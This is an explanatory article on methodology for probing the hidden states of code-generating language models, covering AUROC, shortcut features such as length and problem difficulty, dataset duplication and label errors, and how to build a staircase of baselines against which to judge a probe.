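# Baselines and shortcut controls in probing studies of code-generation models

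## What does a probe of a code-generating model measure, and what does a high score leave open?

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the text the network is processing. Researchers interested in linguistics popularized the method in the late 2010s, when they used it to test whether a layer's activations revealed parts of speech or sentence length. Studies of code-generating language models now use probes to predict whether a program will pass its tests or contain a security flaw.

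These probes often score well. A high score means that the activations contain information that predicts correctness in the data tested, but it doesn't establish what that information is. The activations may represent whether the program is correct, or they may reflect the length of the prompt or the difficulty of the problem, which researchers could measure without looking inside the model. To tell these cases apart, researchers compare the probe with baselines (predictors that don't use the activations under study) and run further controls.

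### Hidden states and the probe

A language model handles text as tokens, short chunks such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a word. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that each layer adds to the vector. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms the result. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, an open model for programming, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, so a program of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats.

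To build a probe, a researcher picks a layer and a token position, collects the hidden state there for many programs, and fits a classifier while the language model itself stays frozen. The usual choice is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each of its dimensions, b is a constant, and p is the predicted probability that the program is correct. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for correct programs and low for faulty ones. Logistic regression takes only a weighted sum, so it can find a property only if it lies along a single direction in the space of hidden states. A larger classifier can find more, but it makes it harder to tell whether the hidden state contained the answer or the classifier computed it.

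### Labels, benchmarks and splits

Training a probe requires labels, and for code these come from running the program. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard argument for this. Comparing a program with a reference solution fails because a great many different programs do the same job, and human developers already judge code by unit tests. A unit test runs the program on a given input and checks the output. A candidate is one program sampled from the model for a given problem, and it counts as correct if it passes every test.

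Three benchmarks supply most of the problems in the studies discussed here. HumanEval, released by Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. LiveCodeBench (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, with about 17 tests each. Its problems are dated, so evaluators can use only those newer than a model's training data. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) describes BigCodeBench as a set of practical tasks that call libraries and APIs.

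Strictly, a correctness probe predicts whether a program passes a particular test suite, and a faulty program can pass. Jain and colleagues note that adding tests to HumanEval lowered measured performance by up to 8%, so some programs labelled "correct" under the original tests are faulty.

Researchers fit the probe on one part of the data, the training set, and score it on another, the test set. How they divide the data matters a good deal for code, because most studies sample several candidate solutions per problem. If candidates for the same problem land in both sets, the probe can score well by identifying the problem and predicting from how often its training candidates passed. Keeping all of a problem's candidates in the same set prevents this. Researchers also have to choose the layer without using the test set. If they try 32 layers and report the best test score, that score is partly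 due to chance.

### Pooled AUROC

Most recent studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the share of all pairs of one correct and one faulty candidate in which the probe gives the correct one the higher score, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Pooled AUROC uses pairs formed from the candidates for all problems together.

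Here are six invented candidates for two problems:

| Candidate | Problem | Tests | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | passed | 0.9 |
| A2 | A | failed | 0.8 |
| A3 | A | passed | 0.7 |
| B1 | B | failed | 0.4 |
| B2 | B | passed | 0.3 |
| B3 | B | failed | 0.2 |

Three passes and three failures make nine pairs. A1 outscores all three failures. A3 outscores B1 and B3 but scores below A2. B2 outscores only B3. The pass scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so the pooled AUROC is 0.67.

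Five of the nine pairs compare a candidate for problem A with a candidate for problem B, and the probe gets four of those right because it scores every candidate for A higher. On the four pairs that compare candidates for the same problem, it gets two right, which is chance level. For this reason, Campos and colleagues warn that pooled AUROC needs to be reported alongside a measure of how well a predictor ranks the candidates for a single problem.

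AUROC differs from accuracy, which is the share of candidates whose scores fall on the correct side of a cut-off. Halving every score in the table doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC is still 0.67. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the probe would then classify every candidate as faulty, and accuracy would fall from four in six to three in six.

### A model case

*Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) is an early study of this kind, and most of the questions about probes of code apply to it. It used five open models: two sizes of DeepSeek Coder, two of Code Llama, and Magicoder. Each model wrote ten candidate solutions for every problem in HumanEval, MBPP (500 further standalone problems) and DevEval (1,825 tasks set inside existing software projects). The labels came from the benchmarks' own tests.

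For the main comparison, they used the hidden state of the last generated token at the last layer, reasoning that this vector reflects the prompt and the entire answer. That token may not be part of the program, because these models often add a few sentences of explanation after their code. Their classifier, OPENIA, was a small neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, so it had more capacity than logistic regression. It predicted whether a candidate program passes all its tests.

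In one setting, a classifier trained on DeepSeek Coder-6.7B's hidden states for 90% of a benchmark's problems reached an accuracy of 0.79 on the rest. The same network reached 0.69 when trained instead on embeddings of the finished code from CodeT5+, a separate pretrained code model, and 0.64 with embeddings from CodeBERT, another such model. This is a real baseline, and the gap is sizeable. But CodeT5+ and CodeBERT received only the code, while the hidden states also reflected the problem statement. Some of the ten-point gap over CodeT5+ could therefore come from information about which problems are hard.

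In a second setting, Bui and colleagues trained the classifier on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval. For DeepSeek Coder-6.7B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 0.79 to 0.67, while the CodeT5+ baseline fell only from 0.68 to 0.66. They attribute the drop to the benchmarks' different prompt templates, arguing that hidden states encode the wording of the prompt and that the classifier had come to depend on it.

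The accuracies in this setting look even weaker next to the team's counts of correct programs. DeepSeek Coder-6.7B solved HumanEval problems in 1,294 of 1,640 attempts, so labeling every program correct would give 79% accuracy, compared with the classifier's 65%. For Magicoder, the same rule would give 73%, compared with the classifier's 56%. On the other three models, the classifier beat the better of the two constant answers, all correct or all incorrect, by 5 to 13 points. The team reported accuracy and F1 but not AUROC, so it is hard to tell why the classifier did worse than the rule on two models. It may have ranked the programs badly, or it may have ranked them tolerably but used a cut-off tuned to MBPP, where fewer programs passed.

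Skewed labels can also inflate a classifier's accuracy. On DevEval, the smallest model, DeepSeek Coder-1.3B, failed about 88% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy of 0.86 is no better than would be expected from always predicting "faulty". Three of the comparison methods also reached 0.86.

### Three explanations of a high score

If a probe does clearly better than a constant answer on problems it has never seen, the model may represent correctness, meaning that its hidden states differ between right and wrong programs because the programs are right or wrong. Bui and colleagues lean toward this explanation when they write that the internal signals include "fundamental programming principles". No single control can confirm it, but it becomes more plausible as other explanations are ruled out. Researchers can then intervene, altering the hidden state and watching the output, to test whether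 the model uses what the probe found. This needs a separate test because a hidden state can contain information that the model doesn't use. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model predict the output of short Python programs, and found that a linear probe could recover the answer on average 10.7 layers before the model's own remaining layers could decode it.

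A less impressive explanation for a high score is a shortcut, where the hidden state carries an easier feature of the text that happens to correlate with the label in this dataset. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example from question answering. If a test set mixes easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training ended, nearly all the correct answers fall in the older group, so a "correctness" probe can score well just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. In code, possible shortcuts include prompt length, difficulty and coding style. Baselines test for a shortcut by measuring how well the easy feature predicts the label alone, while residualization, comparisons within one problem and controlled pairs remove the feature.

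Some of Bui and colleagues' results fit a shortcut rather well. They sorted HumanEval problems by difficulty and found that their classifier did best on the easy and hard problems and worst on those in the middle. They suggest that the models tend to be more confident on easy problems and less confident on hard ones, and that this signal helps the classifier but is less distinct at medium difficulty. A classifier that only tracked difficulty would show much the same pattern, since easy problems mostly yield passes and hard ones mostly failures. They also obtained an F1 of 0.70 for Magicoder from the last token at the first layer, where by their own account the tokens have hardly begun to interact, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 at the last layer, depending on the token. The first of 32 layers probably didn't already represent whether the program was correct, and it is more likely that something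 about the way answers end correlates with their correctness. Neither result establishes whether the classifier relied on a shortcut, because the study had no baseline built from the prompt or from simple features of the answer.

A probe's position limits what it can measure. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) probed the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and reached an AUROC of 0.88 on 444 LiveCodeBench problems. The model had not yet written any code at that point, so the probe could only be using the problem, and how the model had processed it, to predict whether an attempt would succeed.

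The remaining explanation for a high score is memorisation. With thousands of dimensions and a few thousand examples, a classifier can fit the training labels through accidental patterns unrelated to correctness. When applied to Code Llama-7B, the network in the OPENIA study had more than half a million weights in its first layer alone, compared with 4,628 labelled MBPP programs. Testing on unseen problems detects simple memorisation, and control tasks, which use deliberately random labels, show how much a classifier of a given size can memorise. Memorisation is probably the least serious concern for a logistic regression when the training and test sets share no problems. The risk grows with the size of the classifier and with any overlap between the two sets.

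How much the right explanation matters depends on what the probe is for. Campos and colleagues describe probes as monitors that need little extra computation, because they reuse activations the model computes anyway. They add that probes could be used to select which programs get a full test run, and that developers already deploy them as a first stage of monitoring. Bui and colleagues used their classifier to pick the best of several candidates, which raised the average share of problems solved by about 7%. A shortcut can be good enough for these uses as long as it keeps working. Barez and colleagues similarly defend probes for detection but reject them as proof of how a model works. But a monitor trained on one benchmark will usually be applied to other projects and languages, where prompts are longer or the style is different, and a probe that relied on the old pattern then fails without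 warning. Even on the original data, a probe that tracks only difficulty can't be used to choose among candidates, because it gives all ten candidates for a problem about the same score.

Researchers also use probes as evidence of what a model "knows". A shortcut invalidates that evidence even if the probe's score never drops. For example, if the probe was responding to the length of the question, its score doesn't show that the model can tell its own correct code from its faulty code.

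## Which easy signals can predict whether code is correct or secure?

An easy signal can mislead a probing study only if it correlates with the label and the probe can find it in the hidden states. Probes can usually find such signals in code models. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) counted simple properties of C and C++ functions, such as local variables and nodes in the syntax tree (the structure a parser builds from the code). They used linear regression to predict the logarithm of each count from the vector a code model passes to its final classification layer. For the number of tree nodes, a rough measure of length, the regression explained 91% of the variance in UniXcoder (125 million parameters) and 80% in CodeGen 2.5 (7 billion). The team had fine-tuned both models to detect vulnerabilities, so the figures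 may differ for a frozen model, but a linear probe can clearly pick up length.

Here are six invented programs in which length alone separates the passes from the failures:

| Program | Lines | Tests | Length score (20 − lines) | Correctness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 8 | passed | 12 | 1 |
| P2 | 11 | passed | 9 | 1 |
| P3 | 14 | passed | 6 | 1 |
| P4 | 23 | failed | −3 | 0 |
| P5 | 27 | failed | −7 | 0 |
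| P6 | 35 | failed | −15 | 0 |

Suppose the hidden state holds only the program's length and a 1 or 0 for whether it is correct. A probe that uses only length can score each program as 20 minus its number of lines, and a probe that uses only correctness can copy the 1 or 0. Both rank all nine pairs of a passing and a failing program correctly, so both have an AUROC of 1. Logistic regression trained on these programs would probably put some weight on both numbers, but its AUROC wouldn't show how much it put on each. Testing it on more programs where the short ones pass and the long ones fail wouldn't show this either.

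The two probes perform differently only on programs that break the pattern between length and correctness. Adding a correct program of 30 lines and a faulty one of 9 leaves the correctness probe's AUROC at 1, but the length probe then ranks 11 of the 16 pairs of correct and faulty programs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.69.

### The problem

All candidate programs for a problem share a prompt, and a model solves some problems much more often than others. Anything that distinguishes easy problems from hard ones therefore predicts whether a candidate passes. Suppose a model passes 90% of its attempts at easy problems and 20% at hard ones, with equally many attempts at each. A predictor that uses only whether the problem is easy or hard gets a pooled AUROC of 0.85.

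The length of the problem statement can stand in for difficulty, because a longer statement often means more conditions to satisfy and more special cases to miss. Topic and library can also predict the label. For example, if a model handles one plotting library well and often misuses another, the library's name in the prompt predicts whether the code is correct. If a model does better on LiveCodeBench problems from one contest site than on those from the others, the way that site words its prompts can also predict the label.

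Programming language is a shortcut when a dataset mixes languages with different failure rates, and it can also affect how well a detector appears to work. In *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, language models' F1 at detecting vulnerabilities in functions was highest for Java, lower for C++ and lowest for C, and it rose with function length in all three languages. The review suggests that longer functions may be easier for the models, but F1 also rises when vulnerable functions become more common, even if the detector doesn't improve. A detector that catches half of all vulnerable functions and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones has an F1 of 0.29 if 5% of functions are vulnerable, and about 0.63 if half are. Comparing F1 across lengths or languages is therefore only informative if the share of vulnerable functions is similar.

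### The program

Most measurements of shortcuts in the program itself come from vulnerability detection, where researchers usually fine-tune a model to classify single functions as vulnerable or safe. These results matter for probes too, because any classifier trained on a dataset can use its shortcuts.

Function length is the clearest of these signals. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) released PrimeVul, now a common test set, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless C and C++ functions from open-source projects. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted PrimeVul's training functions into five groups by length. Vulnerable functions made up 0.27% of the shortest group and 9.38% of the longest. This is expected, since a single flaw makes the whole function vulnerable and a long function has more places for one.

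A rule that ranked functions by length alone reached an AUROC of 0.813 at identifying vulnerable functions in the test set. CodeBERT, fine-tuned for the same task, reached 0.836. When Bian and colleagues compared only vulnerable and safe functions whose lengths differed by at most about 5%, the length rule fell to 0.502, roughly chance, and CodeBERT fell to 0.670. CodeBERT had evidently learned something besides length, but much less than its overall score suggests.

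Simple counts of code features can predict vulnerabilities about as well as fine-tuned language models. Weissberg and colleagues trained a classifier on 23 such counts, including loops, type casts and pointer operations, and it reached an F1 of 20.3% on PrimeVul. UniXcoder, the best of the language models they fine-tuned, reached 20.7%, and random guessing gave 4.4%. The number of local variables alone gave over 90% of the F1 achieved with all 23 counts.

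Equal scores don't prove that two predictors use the same information, so Weissberg and colleagues ran further checks. Adding the 23 counts to the language models' own vectors changed F1 by less than 0.14 percentage points on average, which suggests that the counts added no new information. They also tested whether changes in the counts between earlier and later versions of each function explained changes in the models' predictions. The counts explained 42% of the variance for UniXcoder but almost none for the two 7-billion-parameter models. Because deeper analysis should have produced better scores, Weissberg and colleagues suspect that the larger models rely on other simple features. This is plausible, but they didn't identify those features.

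Individual words can be informative as well. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on nothing but the number of times each word occurs in a function. They compared it with the best published method on three datasets:

| Dataset | F1 from word counts | F1 of best published method |
|---|---|---|
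| BigVul | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The BigVul result is striking, although duplicated functions may account for some of it. The Devign result is weaker than it looks, because 47.9% of the functions in that dataset are vulnerable, so calling every function vulnerable would give an F1 of about 0.65. Accuracy is more informative here. Word counts reached 0.63 and the best method reached 0.68, while always answering "safe" would give about 0.52. On DiverseVul, word counts did much worse than the best method. Risse and colleagues say they showed that the datasets could be exploited, but didn't prove that the published methods exploit them.

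PrimeVul has no exact duplicates between its training and test sets, but simple word statistics still do well on it. Bian and colleagues trained logistic regression on TF-IDF features (weighted word counts) and got an AUROC of 0.848, slightly above CodeBERT's. With lengths matched, the regression's AUROC was 0.647.

Comments should have no effect on whether code is vulnerable, but they can change a detector's prediction. Bian and colleagues took 133 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a longer, fixed one. CodeBERT gave the vulnerable version the higher score in only 12% of pairs. When they padded the vulnerable version with unrelated comments until it was longer than the fixed one, the share rose to 91%. CodeBERT responded to what the added text looked like as well as to length. When the padding made both versions equally long, the share was 83% with real comments taken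 from other functions, but 28% with comments made up only of hyphens.

Names may also help predict whether code is correct or secure, since a function name like `unsafe_copy` or a variable name like `tmp2` may reflect how careful the programmer was. There is older evidence that code models don't depend heavily on names. In *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023) hid the comparison operator in an `if` statement and had a small code model, GraphCodeBERT, fill it in. Replacing local variable names with `var1`, `var2` and so on lowered its accuracy by no more than about 4%. But this only shows that the model could restore an operator without informative names. Its hidden states may still encode the names, and a probe could use them even if the model doesn't.

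Truncation can remove the flaw from a model's input. CodeBERT processes only the first 510 tokens of a function, and Bian and colleagues found that among vulnerable PrimeVul functions longer than 4,000 tokens, 79% of the fixes lay entirely beyond that point. In those cases, the model receives the same input for the vulnerable and fixed versions. If it still gives these functions higher vulnerability scores than safe ones, it must be using something other than the flaw.

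### How the examples were collected

Authorship can predict correctness when a study takes its correct and faulty programs from different sources. If the correct programs are a benchmark's human-written reference solutions and the faulty ones are a model's failed attempts, the two groups will also differ in indentation, number of comments, variable names, and perhaps whether an explanation follows the code. A probe could then do very well by recognising whether a person or a model wrote each program. Sampling both kinds from the same model, as Bui and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

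Security datasets usually take the vulnerable version of a function from just before a patch and the safe version from just after it. This keeps the project and topic the same, but the patch introduces superficial differences. Fixes often add a check, and the fixed version is longer in 81.1% of PrimeVul's training pairs, even though longer functions are more likely to be vulnerable across the whole dataset. The length rule that reached an AUROC of 0.813 overall therefore identifies the vulnerable version in only 13.6% of the test pairs. CodeBERT does so in 41.9%, also below the 50% expected by chance.

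The safe functions in the training data partly determine which pattern a model learns. In Bian and colleagues' version of BigVul, 98% of the vulnerable training functions appear alongside their fixed versions, and CodeBERT ranked 60.2% of test pairs correctly. When they retrained the model without the fixed versions, the figure fell to 47.8%. When they also made vulnerability rise more steeply with function length, as it does in PrimeVul, the figure fell further, to 45.3%. F1 was 0.57 in all three cases, so the usual metric did not reflect the change in the model's behaviour.

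Many datasets label every function changed by a security patch as vulnerable, and many of these labels are wrong. Risse and colleagues had two security researchers examine 100 functions labeled vulnerable from each of three datasets. Only 39% in BigVul, 47% in Devign and 65% in DiverseVul contained a real vulnerability. Ding and colleagues found an even lower 24% for Devign. A common cause of error is a fix that changes how other code must call the repaired function. For example, if the fix adds a buffer-size parameter, every caller must change too, and the dataset labels all of them vulnerable. The repaired function's name then predicts the label, even though nothing was wrong with the callers.

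Even with accurate labels, a probe can pick up traces of the patch, such as added length, instead of vulnerability. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on SVEN, a set of manually checked pairs of vulnerable and secure code. Ding and colleagues checked a sample of SVEN's vulnerable functions and found 94% of the labels correct. The probes did better than asking the same models directly, which often worked no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models have precise internal representations of vulnerability, but a probe that responded only to added length could also beat a prompt that performs at chance. Each probe had about 50 to 150 training examples and thousands of dimensions to fit them with, so a length baseline trained on the same examples would be an important comparison.

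### The split between training and test data

Programmers copy code, and a classifier that has seen one copy in training can recognise another in the test set. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, measured duplication in ten collections of code. He counted two files as near-duplicates if they shared most of their names and literal values. Duplicates made up 4.7% to 68.7% of the files, depending on the collection, even though the collections' creators had already tried to remove exact copies.

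He then scored existing models on test sets with and without the files that also appeared in training. A system for guessing variable names in JavaScript got 55.0% right with the duplicates and 34.4% without them. In a separate experiment, he varied the size of a simple language model and found that duplicates inflated the scores of larger versions more. Duplicates can therefore make the larger of two models look better just because it memorises more. Logistic regression can memorise less, but near-identical programs have near-identical hidden states, so it will also tend to label the copy in the test set correctly.

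Six years later, Ding and colleagues found the same problem. Ignoring differences in spacing, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul had an exact copy in the training set, as did 18.9% of those in CVEfixes, another collection built from security patches. Random splitting had also scattered functions from the same patch across training and test sets, and a single patch often repairs the same mistake in several places. For PrimeVul, they removed the copies, kept each patch's functions together, and put the most recent patches in the test set.

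StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, had an F1 of 68% when trained and tested on BigVul. The same trained model scored 3% on PrimeVul, and retraining it on PrimeVul raised its score only to 18%. The drop can't all be attributed to leakage, because PrimeVul also has different labels and a smaller share of vulnerable functions, which lowers F1. Allamanis's comparison isolates the effect of leakage better because it changes only which files count towards the score.

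Even when they aren't copies, functions from the same repository share naming habits and libraries. If that repository has an unusually high proportion of faulty code, these conventions predict the label. Splitting the data into training and test sets by repository prevents this and also removes many duplicates between the sets. In one large Java collection, Allamanis found that it cut the share of test files with a near-duplicate in training from 24.1% to 8.9%. For generated solutions, keeping all candidates for a problem in the same set has a similar effect, but it doesn't catch nearly identical problems that appear under different names in two benchmarks.

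Sometimes duplicates belong in the test data. Allamanis discusses a tool that restores readable names to obfuscated JavaScript. Its users often submit files that bundle well-known libraries, and the tool is meant to recognise them, so a test set without those libraries would understate how useful it is. This reason for keeping duplicates doesn't apply to a probe meant to judge newly written code.

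### When a surface feature is part of the fault

Some simple features that predict failure are not shortcuts, because they cause the failure. For example, a function that is supposed to return a total but has no `return` statement fails its tests because the statement is missing. A reader can notice this without understanding the rest of the program.

A useful way to tell a shortcut from a legitimate cue is to ask whether changing the feature alone would change the code's true label. Adding ten lines of comments makes a program longer but doesn't affect its test results, so length is a shortcut. Restoring a missing `return` can turn a failure into a pass, so its absence is a legitimate cue. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, instead looks for surface patterns that are "not logically necessary for the classification task". That wording is a little too broad for code because it also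 covers a missing `return`, which isn't necessary for failure since programs fail for many other reasons.

The same feature can be a legitimate signal in one dataset and not in another. Many contest programs print their answer, so a missing `return` doesn't indicate a fault in them. In Python, inconsistent indentation can stop a program from running, but the choice between two spaces and four is only style. Programs cut off by the model's output limit are usually broken, so a probe that detects them is detecting a real fault, but a count of output tokens would find them too.

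A legitimate cue can also be too narrow for the claim a study makes. Suppose half the faulty programs in a dataset lack a `return` and every correct program has one. A probe that detects only whether a `return` is present gets an AUROC of 0.75. It has found real faults, but that score wouldn't show that the model represents correctness in general.

Whether a function is vulnerable often depends on code elsewhere. In one example from Risse and colleagues, a function divides by a number its caller supplies, which is dangerous only if some caller can supply zero. All 151 of the truly vulnerable functions they examined depended on outside context. For 82 of 90 "secure" functions, they could invent a context that would make the function vulnerable. They conclude that spurious correlations are the only plausible explanation for the high scores of detectors that are given one function at a time.

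A missing check for zero makes a vulnerability more likely, even when the function's callers determine whether there is one, so a detector that responds to the missing check is using a relevant signal. The number of local variables may be a reasonable guide to which functions a security team should review first, but adding an unused variable doesn't make a function any less safe.

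## How is a staircase of baselines built?

Length, difficulty and word choice can each predict whether code is correct, so a probe's score means little until researchers know how well these signals predict correctness on their own. To find out, they build a baseline staircase, an ordered set of predictors with a constant guess at the bottom, the probe at the top, and simpler information at each step down. They train and test all the predictors on the same labels and programs, then check which ones do about as well as the probe.

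The term "staircase of baselines" isn't standard, but several recent studies build something similar. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares its probe with "four baselines of increasing leniency". *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of shortcuts in physics questions, uses the term "non-activation baselines". *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) orders its predictors by "access level", from the text of a model's reply up to its hidden states.

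"Baseline" can also mean a simpler probe on hidden states, as it does in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis on predicting code correctness. Comparing a more elaborate probe with this baseline shows whether the added complexity is justified, but it can't expose a shortcut, because both probes may use the same one from the hidden states.

### The steps, from the top down

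| Step | Input to the classifier | What the input lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Hidden state from a middle or late layer | |
| Token-embedding layer | The same model's token vectors before its first layer | Token order and context |
| Text embeddings | One vector for the whole text, from another model | Anything from inside the model under study |
| Structural features | Syntax-tree node counts, nesting depth, number of branches | Names, literal values, the problem statement |
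| TF-IDF | Weighted token counts | Most of the token order |
| Metadata | Language, difficulty tier, source | Any difference between two candidates in the same language for the same problem |
| Length | One number | Everything else |
| Majority class | Nothing | Everything |

The text given to the lower steps should depend on the probe's position. For a probe at the last token of the prompt, the baselines should use only the problem statement, and structural features cannot be computed because there is no program yet. For a probe at the last token of the code, the text baselines need both the prompt and the program.

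**The token-embedding layer.** Before its first layer, a language model looks up a stored vector for each token. The vector for `return` is the same in every program, and information about how tokens relate enters only in the later layers. If a probe on layer 20 scores the same as the same kind of probe on the embeddings, the choice of tokens is enough to explain the score, so the result is no evidence that the model's processing added anything.

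This baseline can be misleading if it uses only the last token's embedding. Prompts often end with the same formatting token, so the embedding is identical for every problem and the probe scores at chance whatever the task. The layer-20 probe would then seem to gain a lot from the model's processing, when much of the gain might come from access to the other tokens. Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens avoids this problem. Averaging isn't needed when the label belongs to a single word, as in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), which probes for grammatical categories and includes raw embeddings among its baselines.

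**Text embeddings.** A text-embedding model turns a passage into one vector, which can reflect word order, context and a good deal of general knowledge. If a classifier trained on these vectors performs as well as the probe, another model can extract an equally useful signal from the text alone. This undermines any claim that the code-writing model has special information about its own programs. But the signal isn't necessarily superficial, because a strong embedding model may itself represent whether a program works.

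A more sophisticated baseline isn't always stronger. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the kind of capability a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes got the targeted property right 79% of the time. A classifier on sentence embeddings from the E5 model scored about 62%, as did classifiers on word counts and n-grams (short sequences of words or characters).

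A parser can supply structural features, which describe a program's shape. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026), a study of detecting machine-written code, used an estimate of syntax-tree depth, counts of loops and conditionals, and cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the program). *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education* (2026) used ten syntax-tree counts, including function calls, comparisons and `return` statements. It replaced each skewed count x with log(1 + x), which keeps a few very large programs from dominating. It also kept programs that didn't parse and marked them with an indicator, which is useful when the label is correctness because a program that doesn't parse fails its tests.

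Structural features can't show that a loop should have used `<=` instead of `<`. If they predict as well as the probe does, the probe's score is no evidence of anything beyond the program's size and shape.

**TF-IDF.** This baseline multiplies the number of times a token occurs in a text by a factor that is larger for rarer tokens:

weight = count × log(N / n)

In TF-IDF, a token's inverse document frequency factor is ln(N/n), where N is the number of training texts and n is the number that contain the token. If 380 of 400 programs contain `return`, its factor is 0.05. If only eight contain `heapq`, a Python module for priority queues, its factor is 3.9. Logistic regression on TF-IDF weights can use topic, libraries, names and keywords, but it ignores token order, so it treats `a - b` and `b - a` identically. If this baseline matches the probe's score, vocabulary is enough to explain that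 score.

Tools made for English can weaken this baseline without anyone noticing. By default, the TF-IDF function in the Python library scikit-learn discards punctuation and single-character words, which removes `+`, `<=` and `i`. These tokens matter in code. *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) found that masking punctuation hurt a code model's probes on almost every task, while masking keywords had little effect. One remedy is to add short character sequences, which preserve operators. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used both word-level and character-level TF-IDF, though not on code.

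The metadata baseline uses only the language, difficulty tier and contest site, which describe the task and not the particular attempt. If it predicts as well as the probe, the probe may only be tracking which problems are hard.

A single field can be enough to predict the label almost perfectly. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a model had to give the catalogue identifier of a security weakness or attack technique from its description, and a response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that didn't exist. For Qwen2.5-7B, a baseline that used only the identifier the model had written reached an AUROC of 0.983. The label depended only on the identifier, and the same identifiers could appear in both training and test responses, so the classifier could memorize the label for each one.

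Some fields don't belong in a baseline because they give away the label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tests whether hidden states reveal that a question is about events after the model's training cutoff. The study leaves the dataset's category field out of that comparison because the field is the label under another name and so predicts it perfectly. Difficulty tiers based on how often the studied model solved the test problems would leak the label in a similar way.

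A length baseline uses the number of tokens in the prompt, the program or both. If it predicts as well as the probe, there is no reason to credit the probe with finding anything more interesting. Di Cicco's probe at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.657 for prompt length, but length was his only baseline. His LiveCodeBench problems were labeled easy, medium or hard, so he could have added a difficulty baseline with almost no extra work, and it would have tested a more plausible shortcut.

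The majority-class baseline always predicts the most common training label. Its accuracy is that label's share of the test set, and its AUROC is always 0.5. A probe with the same AUROC ranks programs no better than chance.

A probe can beat every baseline individually and still do no better than several of them combined. Suppose a classifier has an AUROC of 0.65 using length alone, 0.74 using difficulty alone, and 0.79 using both. A probe at 0.78 beats each single-feature baseline but not the combined one. Including a baseline with all the simple features helps catch this. Li and colleagues combined five groups of features this way and checked that the combination scored no more than 0.02 below any single group, since extra features can also lower a classifier's test score.

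### Rules for a fair comparison

All the predictors need the same text, labels and split, with every candidate for a problem on one side of the split. The CodeT5+ baseline in the OPENIA study didn't get the same text. Anything estimated from data before the classifier runs, such as the TF-IDF vocabulary or the averages used to standardise features, has to come from the training set alone. Li and colleagues did this for both the baselines and the probe.

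The baselines should also be tuned as much as the probe. Logistic regression usually has a penalty that keeps its weights small, and the strength of this penalty can change the score considerably. If researchers try five strengths for the probe and leave the TF-IDF classifier on its default, part of the gap between their scores comes from the extra tuning. Campos and colleagues limited each method in their code-correctness study to one free parameter, which was the layer for methods based on hidden states and a temperature for output confidence.

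Baselines with only a few inputs need a nonlinear model. Suppose very short programs fail because they are unfinished, very long ones fail because the model strayed from the task, and those in between usually pass. Logistic regression on length would do badly, because its predicted chance of success can only rise or fall steadily with length. A linear probe could still exploit length, because some of the hidden state's thousands of dimensions might be large only for programs of medium length. Using a random forest or gradient boosting for the length baseline removes this advantage. Di Cicco tried both, as well as a small neural network, and got AUROCs of 0.642, 0.649 and 0.657. None beat logistic regression, so in his data the length baseline wasn't weak because it was linear.

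Choosing the probe's layer on the test data can make the probe appear to beat its baselines when it has no real advantage. If probes on 29 layers had no real signal, and their accuracies varied independently around chance with a standard error of two percentage points, the best of them would be about four points above chance on average. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation is smaller, but it can still exceed the gap a study reports. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* takes the best of 29 layers and the best of four baselines, and its author warns that a lead of a couple of points may come from this selection alone.

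Studies can avoid the problem in several ways. Di Cicco chose the layer by cross-validation inside each of 50 training sets, then scored the chosen probe once on the matching test set. Li and colleagues fixed the layer in advance at 70% of the model's depth. Fixing the layer is simpler and involves no selection, but it may miss the layer where the signal is strongest.

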